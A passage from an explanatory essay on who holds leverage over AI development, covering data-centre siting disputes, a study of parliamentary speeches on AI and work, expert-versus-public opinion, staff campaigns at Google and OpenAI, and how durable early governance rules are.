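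Some authorities have set rules for a whole region, and Marciniak gives Ireland and Ohio as examples. In 2025, Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy that requires data centres connecting to the grid to provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. In Ohio, large new data centres served by the utility AEP must pay for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less. The charge protects other customers from paying for power lines that a company requests and then doesn't need.

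Residents have also used the courts. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court ruled that the assessment of a planned Google data centre in Cerrillos, part of water-stressed Santiago, had to consider climate change. Google later said it would redesign the project to use air cooling, which needs far less water.

The city council of Tucson, Arizona, had a similar effect in August 2025, when it voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The vote denied the developer city water, which gave the council enough leverage to change the project but not to stop it. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a design that needs little water for cooling.

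In all of these cases, residents influenced where companies build and what they pay for, but gained no say over the AI that runs in the buildings. To influence that, many places would have to refuse data centres at once and make compute scarce enough for AI companies to offer something in return. They would give up tax revenue and construction jobs, so a company could probably find some places that would accept. Local leverage also weakens once a data centre has its permits, although the company can't move the building and still depends on regulators for power.

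### Voters and displaced workers

Voters can influence governance by threatening to support another party, but only if another party offers what they want. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines what parties have offered so far, using about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches, and a language model classified 5,317 of them as concerning work. The model, which was not given the speaker's party, then recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what they proposed to do. Its judgements of relevance matched a person's on 97.8% of the 538 speeches used to check it.

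The speakers' proposals fell into four groups:

- Support for AI through investment or wider adoption made up 55.2% of the proposals.
- Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%.
- Training made up 20.6%.
- Compensation, such as unemployment benefits, shorter working hours or a basic income, made up only 2.3%.

Parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat to workers. In speeches with a clear view on this, radical-left speakers called AI a threat about nine times in ten, while conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers called it an opportunity 80% to 86% of the time. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but on balance they supported adoption. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

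Displaced workers who want slower adoption may therefore have only a small party to turn to, and threatening to switch parties has little effect if most other parties share their current party's position. The people who have lost most so far may also be less able to make that threat. Young people whom firms never hired may not know that AI played a part, and they vote less than older people.

Organised groups seem to have received more attention. Copyright and the protection of creative and media work was the largest topic in speeches that favoured regulation, at 36.1%, compared with 27.2% for safeguards against job loss and 13% for the use of algorithms to manage workers and related protections. Creative workers are a small part of the workforce, but they have unions, famous members and existing legal rights to defend. Chueri and Törnberg did not test whether these advantages explain the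 difference.

The study also looks at speeches rather than laws, and it covers an early period. Less than 1% of parliamentary speeches in 2026 were about AI and work, though the share was rising. If many voters lost their jobs and blamed AI, parties could change position within one election.

### How far strong groups differ from the public

The groups with the most leverage over AI are more optimistic about it than the public is. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed about 5,400 American adults and 1,000 AI experts in 2024. It found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs (73%, compared with 23% of the public).

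Yet more than half of both the experts and the public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The experts included academics as well as company employees, so staff at the leading AI companies may hold different views. Still, the survey suggests that AI specialists could represent the public fairly well on whether to have stricter rules, but much less well on how AI will affect ordinary jobs.

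The widest gap between voters and politicians may be over the speed of AI development. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, around the time that METR found one of the leading companies moving at twice its earlier pace. In parliaments, speakers proposed supporting AI more than twice as often as restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg caution that they can't prove parties are ignoring voters, because opinion surveys cover different countries and periods. People can also want both slower development and more investment in AI for hospitals. Many voters who dislike the pace of AI may still choose a party for its policies on prices or immigration, so politicians risk little by disappointing them on AI.

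### Own tasks or wider interests

Even a group that shares the public's worries may use its leverage for something else. Screenwriters used theirs mainly to protect their own pay and credit, Samsung's chip workers to share in profits, and licensed professions to keep tasks for their members. Mateescu and colleagues cite a UC Berkeley Labor Center review that found some unions and worker organisations also call for AI that puts the public good ahead of private gain. Some of these principles appear in union contracts, but a general principle costs an employer much less than a staffing rule, so what a union is willing to strike for is better evidence of its priorities.

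Google's staff campaigned for a wider interest in 2018, since Project Maven threatened neither their jobs nor their pay, and their pressure made the company more cautious. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of leverage in their revolt, but their motives are harder to classify. Many believed that the board was destroying the company, but they also owned shares, and a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Their victory weakened a check on OpenAI by removing most of a board whose duty was to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'.

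A group is more likely to act on behalf of outsiders when it shares their risk. AI researchers would suffer from a catastrophic accident like everyone else, so they have a personal reason to oppose an unsafe release. They have no such reason to demand higher taxes on AI companies, and those taxes would reduce the value of the shares they own. Their influence could make AI safer without helping the workers it displaces.

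A group's narrow demands can also affect people outside it. Ohio's power charges help every household that shares the grid. But if a town turns away a data centre to protect its water, the company may build it somewhere with less water and weaker rules.

### Whether early rules outlast the leverage behind them

Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after the protest that won it. By then staff had less influence, rivals were taking military contracts, and the company could change its principles without anyone else's consent. The White House accord could be just as fragile, since a later administration may not care whether companies keep their commitments.

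Rules last longer when someone outside the company has to agree to end them. The railways, for example, needed Congress to free them from the locomotive firemen's contract. Chilean residents could go to court in 2024 without any leverage over Google, because environmental law already gave them the right to challenge a project.

Anthropic's trust falls somewhere in between. It has no expiry date, and its trustees' powers don't depend on anyone still needing staff or investors. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could override it if both groups agreed. If AI replaced most employees, far fewer people would have to agree, and the remaining employees might depend heavily on the founders.

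A rule is also more secure if it gives another group a reason to defend it. Ohio's households benefit from the power charges every month, so they would have reason to object if the state dropped the charges. Auditors could defend AI rules in the same way. If a law required an independent auditor's approval before a company released a model, auditors could block releases, and they would want to keep the law even after AI staff had lost their own leverage. This would work much better if a public body chose and paid the auditors, because a company that hires its own can replace a strict one.
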